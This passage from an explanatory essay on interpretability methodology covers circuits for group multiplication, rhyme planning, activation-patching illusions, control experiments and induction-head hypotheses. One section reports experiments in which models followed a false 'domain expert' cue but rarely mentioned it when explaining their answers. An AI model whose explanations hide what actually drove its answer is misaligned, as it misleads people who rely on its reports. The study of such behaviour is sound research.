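Researchers can also agree on the components and disagree about the algorithm. A clear example is small networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single permutation $ab$ that has the same effect as applying $b$ and then $a$. This is an example of group multiplication, since the permutations form a mathematical structure called a group.

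Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses matrices. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each permutation $g$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

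The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When $c = ab$, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The network can use several irreducible representations, which can't be split into smaller ones.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network but proposed a different explanation: its neurons test whether the answer belongs to certain sets of permutations, called cosets, such as all permutations that move object 1 to position 5.

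One neuron can test whether $ab$ moves object 1 to position 5. Permutation $b$ first moves object 1 to an intermediate position, and $a$ then moves whatever is in one of the intermediate positions to position 5. Suppose the five intermediate positions are numbered 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the number of the position that $a$ moves to position 5 and subtracts the number of the position where $b$ put object 1. The result is zero exactly when the two positions are the same, which means that $ab$ moves object 1 to position 5. The results of such tests for all 25 combinations of object and position together identify the permutation.

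Stander and colleagues argued that their coset-based account explained most of the evidence for matrix multiplication. For example, the network's scores correlate with the trace formula, but counting the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share would produce the same correlation. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They also found that, for over 99% of neurons, the inputs varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, which the matrix account does not predict.

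Their interventions seemed to confirm the coset account. The neurons use ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero, so each neuron can signal a mismatch in only one direction. If mismatches matter, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then signal them in both directions. After the replacement, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, whereas reversing both did no harm.

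### What separated the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the original results supported it only weakly, because a network that worked differently also passed.

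Wu and colleagues concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, and its inputs are constant on cosets. Both facts follow from a structure that the earlier studies missed, in which the representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors. In one representation for permutations of five objects, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of vectors, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs.

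This account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. In the more common one, the smallest suitable set has five vectors, so a circuit needs at least 25 neurons. In the other, the smallest set has ten vectors and a circuit needs 100. This is useful evidence, but it was not a risky prediction because Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies.

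Their main test was to turn each explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. Anyone can measure accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but a good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a certain accuracy with less work. For each network, Wu and colleagues:

1. Built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculated how far the right answer leads the others in the idealised network.
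3. Calculated the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Counted the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

For example, if the right answer leads by 5 and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also output the right answer.

Across 100 networks, the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it does not specify how the hidden layer would multiply the matrices. The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and calculating this guarantee took about a third as long as trying every pair.

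The new account failed for about half of the networks. In many of these, Wu and colleagues found a specific departure from the proposed structure, such as missing pairs of vectors. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier studies reported, so those properties could not distinguish the networks that the new account explained from the rest. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated the coset account too pessimistically.

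Researchers are still looking for a common explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses mathematically how training leads to irreducible representations. *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, listed as a Fields Institute talk, presented seemingly conflicting circuits as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

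### Planning a rhyme or improvising it

A single intervention can sometimes distinguish between two rival algorithms in a large language model. In an example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

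When a model writes a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", two natural explanations fit the output equally well. The model might improvise, writing most of the second line without a rhyme in mind and choosing a word that rhymes with "grab it" at the end. Or it might plan, choosing "rabbit" before it starts the line and then writing towards it.

An attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests planning, but an improvising model might also have these features active as associations it doesn't use. We can test this by changing the features at the line break. If the model plans, the last word should change, and the rest of the line should change to fit it, whereas an improvising model should usually end on the same word.

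When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". When they also added features for "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green", even though this doesn't rhyme. They then added features for a chosen word in each of 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

Adding "green" shows that the model can write towards a word the experimenter inserted, while suppressing "rabbit" shows that it was using the word it had chosen itself. Together, the two interventions refute the claim that the model only improvises, but they don't show that it always plans. In the other 30% of cases, the intervention may have been too weak, or the model may have chosen the rhyme later.

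### Should papers say what singles out one explanation?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports one causal explanation over others. For activation patching, they list three:

- The circuit includes all the causal pathways.
- The patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
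- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

A high faithfulness score does not establish any of these. Lin and Liu would require authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause, and list the assumptions. Authors would also have to test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption were false.

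In an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed these assumptions in part, and four did not state them. By the audit's standard, none of the papers tested whether its causal claim could be false, although three included a partial check. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, three distinguished them partly, and two did so clearly.

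The audit has serious limits, most of which Lin and Liu acknowledge. They chose the papers deliberately, and a single person rated them. In a follow-up, two raters covered 30 papers but read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so it provides little evidence about whether the papers state their assumptions elsewhere.

Lin and Liu also seem to treat the IOI paper unfairly. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, defined completeness using two parallel circuits, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test. Yet Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues did not engage with the possibility of parallel pathways, and record no test that could have counted against the IOI paper's claim.

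A more basic objection is that we may not need to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or control the network. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, Makou and colleagues treat their circuits as members of a class of interchangeable subgraphs, and recommend running several searches and keeping the connections that most of the searches return.

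This reply works if the explanations are equivalent for the intended use. The two formulations of mechanics are provably equivalent, but researchers can establish that circuit explanations are equivalent only on the inputs and interventions they have tried. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses group multiplication to illustrate the risk that the explanations differ elsewhere. Different training runs produce different representations, and two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they learned different algorithms.

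Whether the circuits need to be told apart also depends on the purpose. Any circuit from the class can be used to predict GPT-2 small's choice of name on familiar templates, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit needs to know whether another pathway would take over.

### Naming the strongest rival

A researcher writing a circuit hypothesis should name its strongest rival, the alternative that best explains the existing evidence, and give a prediction on which the two differ. If nobody can test such a prediction, the researcher should claim only what both accounts share.

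The test also has to be able to favour the rival. Researchers can check this by running the test on a network where the rival is known to be true, as Makou and colleagues did with their two-rule networks.

One hypothesis about the two IOI circuits that share 4.1% of their connections is that they choose the name in different ways. The strongest rival hypothesis is that they carry out the same computation through different connections. Both circuits score 100% on the original prompts, so we cannot use their answers to those prompts to distinguish between the hypotheses.

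Prompts on which the circuits make mistakes would be more informative. For example, we could apply Mahale's test, which checks whether two circuits fail on the same prompts, to sentences in which both names occur twice. We could then replace the position of the repeated name, or the name itself, inside each circuit and see whether both respond the same way.

Until someone runs such tests, the evidence supports the narrower claim that either set of connections is enough to choose the right name on the original prompts when every other connection is set to zero. This claim is compatible with both accounts.

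## Other reasons an intervention can change the output

Suppose we replace one direction in GPT-2 small's activations and its preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. If we had predicted this because we think the direction carries the position of the repeated name, the experiment succeeded. But at least four other explanations predict the same result:

- General damage: the change disrupts something that many tasks need.
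- A correlated variable: the direction carries something that usually changes along with the position.
- Wording: the direction responds to a particular word or template.
- A dormant pathway: the change switches on a route to the output that the model does not normally use.

### General damage

A large effect from removing a circuit is weak evidence if the same components serve many tasks. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of large components shared those components across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

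One remedy is to subtract the damage to other tasks. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) does this with a score that we can write as

$$\text{net} = \min(1, K_{\text{target}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0, K_j)$$

$K$ is the harm from removing the circuit divided by the harm from patching every candidate component, and $j$ indexes the $n$ other tasks. Suppose removing an IOI circuit gives $K = 0.9$ on IOI and 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3 on three other tasks. The improvement on the last task counts as zero, so it doesn't offset the damage to the others. The average damage elsewhere is then 0.3, and the net score is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$.

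Another remedy is to compare the effect of ablating the chosen components with that of ablating random ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) does this for attention heads, using ten random draws of the same number of other heads from the same layers. In the language model OLMoE, ablating the heads selected as IOI name movers changed accuracy 34 times as much as ablating random heads.

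That ratio overstates the result because the random heads' average effect was only half a percentage point. Their effects had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the selected heads' effect of about 17 points was a little over three standard deviations from the random average. The paper also warns that the comparison is unreliable for heads concentrated in the first layer, where the effects of random sets vary widely.

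### Correlated variables

Prompt pairs often differ in more than the variable under test. For example, some tests of verb agreement replace "senators" with "minister", which changes both the number and the noun, so an effect on the verb could come from either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) rebuilt such pairs so that only the number changed. The effects of learned directions were about as large as before, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the explanation, but not other features of plural words, such as their endings.

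### A pathway the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the last alternative with a network that has three hidden neurons and simply outputs its input:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Neuron $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries information from the input to the output.

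Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally and leaves out $h_3$. We run the network on 1 and patch this direction with its value from a run on 5:

1. The hidden activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ for the input 1 and $(5, 0, 5)$ for the input 5.
2. Their components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Moving the first set of activations by that amount along $v$ adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$.
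4. The output is $0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although $h_3$ still holds 1. The patch read the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, and wrote half of that difference into $h_2$, which does.

| What we replace | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
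| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The mixed direction $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Replacing both neurons completely does nothing, while replacing one direction within them has the full effect.

This can happen in many dimensions of an MLP layer's activations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the output, just like $h_1$.

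Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in IOI. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the position of the names in MLP layer 8, at the last token. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also learned a direction in the residual stream just after that layer. They then patched in activations from prompts with the two names in the opposite order:

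| What they replaced | Fall in logit difference | Prompts on which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
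| The same direction, without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would mean the model favored neither name on average, and −8% means its preference for the right name grew slightly. The MLP direction behaves like the mixed direction in the small network. Its effect is substantial, but most of it disappears when the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself is removed. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in the equivalent test, and the S-inhibition heads write to it, as the IOI hypothesis predicts.

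Overfitting to particular sentences does not explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer learned.

They found a similar effect for facts in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", while patching the whole layer had a negligible effect. They also showed that such a patch is closely related to a common way of editing facts in a model's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

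### Is this an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion", but they admit that the layer might instead contain two signals about the names' position that normally cancel out, and that patching one direction would separate them. They consider this unlikely because, by their argument, such directions should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate. It would be surprising if all those layers took part in the computation.

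Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects are facts about how networks spread information across neurons, and that an interpretability method should be able to find them.

They also object that Makelov and colleagues' check would reject $h_3$, the neuron that really carries the signal in the small network. If we remove the part of the $h_3$ direction that can't affect the output and patch only the rest, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

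The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length one, patching it gives the full output of 5. By our calculation, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and 100% with it, so neither version of the check shows that $h_3$ is the better direction. In a network with one output, every direction has the same remaining part after rescaling. A real MLP layer has many outputs, so the check can be more informative there.

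Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a logit difference can halve without changing any answers, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the metric by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with effects of this size could together change the answer.

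The objection to the factual experiment seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training could therefore have found a direction that only makes the model return the other answer, which would reveal little about how the model stores facts.

The two groups dispute the label but largely agree about IOI. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the predicted answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for one in the MLP layer. They concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the names' position. The hypothesis that the name movers normally get the position from this layer is therefore poorly supported, whether or not we call the patching effect an illusion.

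### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the IOI results, both learned directions had larger effects than the whole state that contained them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (November 2026) explain why this is common, and use the effect of copying the whole state as a reference because copying involves no training and transfers only what the network itself computed.

To a first approximation, patching a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by

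$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states, and $w$ measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

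For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does copying only along the direction in which the state changed. Copying along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and copying along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The higher score does not mean that the halfway direction isolates the variable better. If we change $w$ to $(0, 1)$, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and the new $w$ has an effect of 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

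Distributed alignment search usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the patch makes the desired answer more likely. This favours directions whose effects exceed that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models. They began with the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Directions trained with cross-entropy typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. With a loss aimed at the true effect, the typical error was 3.0%. Both losses started from the same directions, so the excess came largely from the training objective.

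In the six smallest models, directions trained with cross-entropy had significantly larger effects than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review containing the word "cherished", copying the whole state at that word in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire review, while the learned direction produced 86%. With attention frozen in later layers, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9%, so it had worked mainly by making later heads attend more to the word.

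Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to every learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, researchers should attribute the difference to the training objective. If copying the whole state has no detectable effect, they should not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

This comparison is useful, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the mixed direction has the same effect as replacing all three neurons, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found has a larger effect than replacing the whole state, so it would fail, even though other tests support it.

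Whole-state effects also need careful interpretation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard patching effect includes both the effect through the patched component and interaction effects, such as those between the inputs to an AND gate.

### Four unit tests for a mechanism

*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes "mechanistic unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. A proposed mechanism should pass four of them:

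- Irrelevant rewording: the effect survives changes in wording that should not matter.
- Matched negatives: the effect disappears on prompts that look similar but lack the property in question.
- Damage elsewhere: the intervention leaves unrelated behaviour intact.
- Cheap baselines: the intervention does better than a simple alternative of the same size.

For IOI, a three-name sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" could serve as a matched negative, since no name repeats and heads that only detect repetition should have nothing to detect. If ablating those heads changed the model's preference between "Mary" and "John" as much as it does on ordinary prompts, they would probably be doing something other than detecting repetition. A simple baseline could be the same number of heads from the same layers, chosen by how much they attend to names.

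The proposal also recommends testing an intervention at several strengths and plotting its effect on the target against the damage it does elsewhere. A researcher who tests only one strength could miss that a large effect occurs only because the intervention damages the model, and that a baseline achieves the same effect with less damage.

In a controlled case study and a small pilot with distilgpt2, a compact relative of GPT-2, some claims looked sound when only the target behaviour was measured, but the tests exposed lexical and negation failures. A mechanism with a lexical failure responds to particular words instead of their meaning. One with a negation failure might treat "not safe" like "safe". These results show that the tests can catch real mistakes, but they are too limited to show how many published circuits would fail.

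### Removing only the variable's identity

A random baseline may be too easy to beat, because it differs from the proposed mechanism in many ways. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, published in September, therefore proposes a control specific to the variable. The researcher:

1. Matches the other factors that could produce the effect, such as the location, the fitting procedure and the type of intervention.
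2. Removes the identity of the variable, for example by scrambling its labels.
3. Measures anything that the match does not guarantee, such as the size of the change to the activations.

Only the part of the effect that exceeds the effect of this control counts as evidence for the variable. Even then, the researcher must check that the control received changes of similar size and that the prompts isolate the variable.

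Eftekharizadeh used this standard to study how models explain their answers. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a false cue, such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)". In three models, the cue raised the share of answers that chose X by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

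Three common kinds of evidence initially suggested that it did.

The first was that a few components seemed to account for the effect. On one set of questions, these components had 2.42 times the effect of random components of the same kind in the same layers. On an independent set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0.

The second was that copying activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage changed the output by 0.194, but activations from a prompt with a different cue changed it by 0.189. In a version that also matched prompt lengths, the difference between the two was indistinguishable from zero. Inserting foreign activations changed the output, but which cue they carried had no detectable effect.

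The third was that a simple linear method could reconstruct differences between cues from the activations, explaining 94% to 97% of the variation on new questions. Eftekharizadeh erased the direction for the cue or replaced its value with the one for another cue. One control used a random direction with a similar spread of activations. A stricter control used a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels. To pass, the cue direction needed a detectable effect, and the controls had to reproduce clearly less than half of it. The controls' effects also had to be close to zero.

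| Model | Largest detectable effect, as a share of changing the cue itself | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | Fails, with no effect for a control to reproduce |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01% | Fails, with a negligible effect and changes of unequal size |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | Fails, because scrambled labels reproduce 61% to 76% of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05% | Passes when replacing the value, but not when erasing it |

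The results from the 3B Llama model show why the stricter control matters. The cue direction clearly outperformed the random direction, so a researcher using only that control might have reported success. The scrambled direction changed the activations by a similar amount, so a larger change does not explain its effect.

The one pass is hard to interpret. In the 1B model, the changes to the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those to the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those to the random one. This difference alone could explain the cue direction's larger effect. In every model, changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain, which is another confound.

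The scrambled control may also be too strict. Eftekharizadeh fitted it to real differences between cues, so it could still contain some information about them. Failing to beat it therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the cue when it explains itself. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments did not establish that the model uses the cue.

### Matching controls to alternatives

The right control depends on the alternative that a researcher wants to rule out:

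| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that would favour it over the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Apply the intervention to unrelated tasks | Those tasks suffer about as much as the target task |
| Generally important components | Ablate random components of the same number and kind in the same layers | The random components have a similar effect |
| A correlated variable | Change that variable while holding the proposed one fixed | The output changes as the hypothesis predicted for its own variable |
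| A particular word or template | Reword the prompts, and add matched negatives that keep the wording but lack the variable | The effect disappears after rewording, or persists on the negatives |
| A response to any foreign activation | Patch from a prompt with a different value of the variable | Both patches change the output equally |
| A dormant pathway | Copy the whole state at the same location | The learned direction has an effect, but the whole state has almost none |
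| An effect inflated by training | Retrain the direction to match the whole-state effect | Most of the excess disappears |
| An effect of the fitting procedure | Fit a direction to scrambled labels | It reproduces most of the effect with changes of similar size |
| A larger change to the activations | Compare the sizes of the changes, then repeat the test with equal sizes | The advantage over the control disappears |

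## A worked example: writing, testing and revising a hypothesis about induction heads

GPT-2 assigns "athan" a much higher probability after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than after "N" alone. Its tokenizer splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", so the text has the form [A][B] ... [A], and the model continues it with [B].

The usual explanation involves two kinds of head that also appear in the IOI circuit. A previous-token head records "N" at the position of "athan". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer finds that record, attends to "athan" and copies it to the output.

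Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this hypothesis on a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They used the attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads.

### The hypothesis in writing

Let $i$ be the position of the second [A] and $j$ the position of [B], so the first [A] is at $j-1$. We can write the hypothesis in nine parts. The paper set no thresholds for passing or failing, so the two percentages below are illustrative.

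- Scope: this one model, on the first 300 tokens of web documents that it didn't see in training. The behaviour is the effect of heads 1.5 and 1.6 on the probability of the actual next token.
- Components and paths: the induction heads' queries use only the token at $i$, and their values use only the token at $j$, both directly from the input. Their keys at $j$ use only the output of head 0.0.
- Variables: the current token at $i$, the preceding token recorded at $j$, and the token at $j$ itself.
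- Computation: attend to the position whose recorded token matches the current one, and raise the score of the token there.
- Intervention: feed text from a random other document to every other path into the two induction heads.
- Metric: the average absolute change in loss per token, compared with the change when both heads receive the other document on every path.
- Prediction: the listed paths explain at least 90% of the two heads' effect.
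- Refuting result: they explain less than 70%. A result in between would support the story only in part.
- Rivals: the heads match more than one token, get their information through other layer-0 heads, or copy earlier tokens without matching anything.

Path patching tests the paths in this list but not the variables or the computation. In the first version, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues let head 0.0 use any token up to $j$, so the hypothesis doesn't require the head to read the preceding token.

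### Four versions

| Version | What changed | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The simple story | 28.2% |
| 2 | Other layer-0 heads may pass on the current token to queries and values, and the preceding token to keys | 48.6% |
| 3 | Queries and keys may use three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| 4 | Head 1.5 may also choose tokens to copy without a match | 73.5% |

The first version fails by a wide margin. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also restricted the three inputs one at a time, leaving the other two intact. The claim about values explained 64.1%, the one about keys 53.3% and the one about queries 48.7%, so no single mistake accounts for the failure.

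The second version came from another look at the attention patterns. Several layer-0 heads attend mostly to their own position and transform the current token in a fixed way. The induction heads could have learned to read these transformed copies as well as the original. Including the copies in the hypothesis raised the score for values to 86.2% and for queries to 72.6%. It also made the hypothesis more complex, because queries and values each had nine possible paths instead of one.

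Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues narrowed the claim about keys by removing all tokens before $j-1$, but broadened it by letting every layer-0 head pass on the token at $j-1$. The score hardly changed, reaching only 55.8%, which suggested that the earlier tokens had mattered.

They also noticed that head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the induction heads might match longer sequences, as in [A1][A2][B] ... [A1][A2]. In the third version, the query uses the three tokens ending at $i$, and the key uses the three tokens before $j$. Three was the shortest window that worked well. The gain was modest, and the hypothesis now had a window length that the researchers had chosen by looking at the results.

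To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens in an article about the musician Jon Batiste. When they restricted head 1.5 to the paths in the third version of the hypothesis, the loss tended to rise on tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" if they had appeared earlier in the article. They proposed that head 1.5 also attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, such as names, regardless of the current token. They call this parroting.

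To do this, the head's keys must contain the token at $j$ itself. That adds nine paths, one direct and one through each layer-0 head. The score rose by 18.3 points, the second-largest gain of the three revisions, but the hypothesis now assigns two functions to head 1.5.

### Checking the parroting explanation

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the third version on two subsets of tokens. The induction subset contains predictions made after tokens for which induction tends to help. The repeats subset contains tokens that had already appeared in the text, leaving out the 200 most common. The paper gives the unexplained and total effects, from which we can calculate the proportions:

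| Tokens | Unexplained effect | Total effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244 | 0.432 | 43.5% |
| Induction subset | 0.219 | 0.907 | 75.9% |
| Repeats subset | 0.777 | 1.444 | 46.2% |

The first row conflicts with the rest of the paper, which gives 55.2% for this version and a total effect of 0.702. Replacing 0.432 with 0.702 would give 65.2%, which still doesn't match. The paper doesn't say so, but the figures may describe head 1.5 alone, since the researchers patched only that head in the Batiste article. This would explain the smaller total effect.

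We should therefore compare these rows only with one another. They fit the parroting explanation, because the third version accounts for induction much better than for repetition in general. But the proportion for all tokens is lower than for either subset, so unless the overlap between the subsets is unusual, the third version must do even worse on the remaining tokens, which are mostly new or very common words. Parroting an uncommon word can't give the right prediction on those tokens, although it could still change the loss by taking probability away from the right word.

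The paper doesn't report the fourth version's scores on the subsets, so we can't tell whether the extra paths helped where they should if the explanation is correct.

### The same mechanism under causal scrubbing

Redwood Research had already studied this mechanism in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022). The model has the same architecture and the same three heads, so it is probably the same model. The researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. They tested the queries, keys and values separately and then together:

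| Version | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Current and preceding tokens through all layer-0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Three-token window | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four layer-0 heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| A specific claim about three of those heads, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

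Before the first test, the researchers asked some of the people who wrote an earlier paper on induction heads to guess the score for the simple story. Their guesses were roughly right, so even people who had helped develop the story didn't expect it to explain everything.

The last two rows show why the highest-scoring hypothesis isn't always the best. Three layer-0 heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so if the current word is "Democratic", they attend to each earlier "Democratic". The third version replaced their attention patterns with patterns from other documents, where the copies are in different places, and this disrupted the signal. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but meant making no claim about how they work.

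The researchers then replaced this exemption with the claim that attending to any copy of a token should have the same effect as attending to the current position, since all copies look the same to a layer-0 head. The score fell to 86%, but the revised hypothesis ruled out more.

We can't compare these percentages with those from path patching, which cover every token. The causal scrubbing study used only predictions made after selected tokens for which induction tends to help, and its scores were lower when the researchers included all tokens.

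The metrics also differ. Causal scrubbing compared average losses, which were 0.160 in the original model and 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated document. The percentages are shares of that 0.053 gap. Path patching averaged the absolute change on each token, so an improvement on one token couldn't cancel out damage on another.

One such improvement occurred in the Batiste article. After "Newport Folk" appears, the original model predicts "Folk" again after the next "Newport", but the next word is actually "Jazz". The patched model is worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" is lower. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* found that such improvements can let a false hypothesis recover the full loss.

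Both studies found that the simple hypothesis fails and that a longer window helps, but they are not independent. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill worked on both. The first two path-patching revisions closely follow changes that had already worked in the earlier study, while parroting was new.

### Revision or rescue

Changing a hypothesis after it fails is a normal part of research, but a change that only protects the hypothesis from the result that refuted it is a rescue. Adding paths deserves particular suspicion, because a hypothesis with more paths rules out fewer results.

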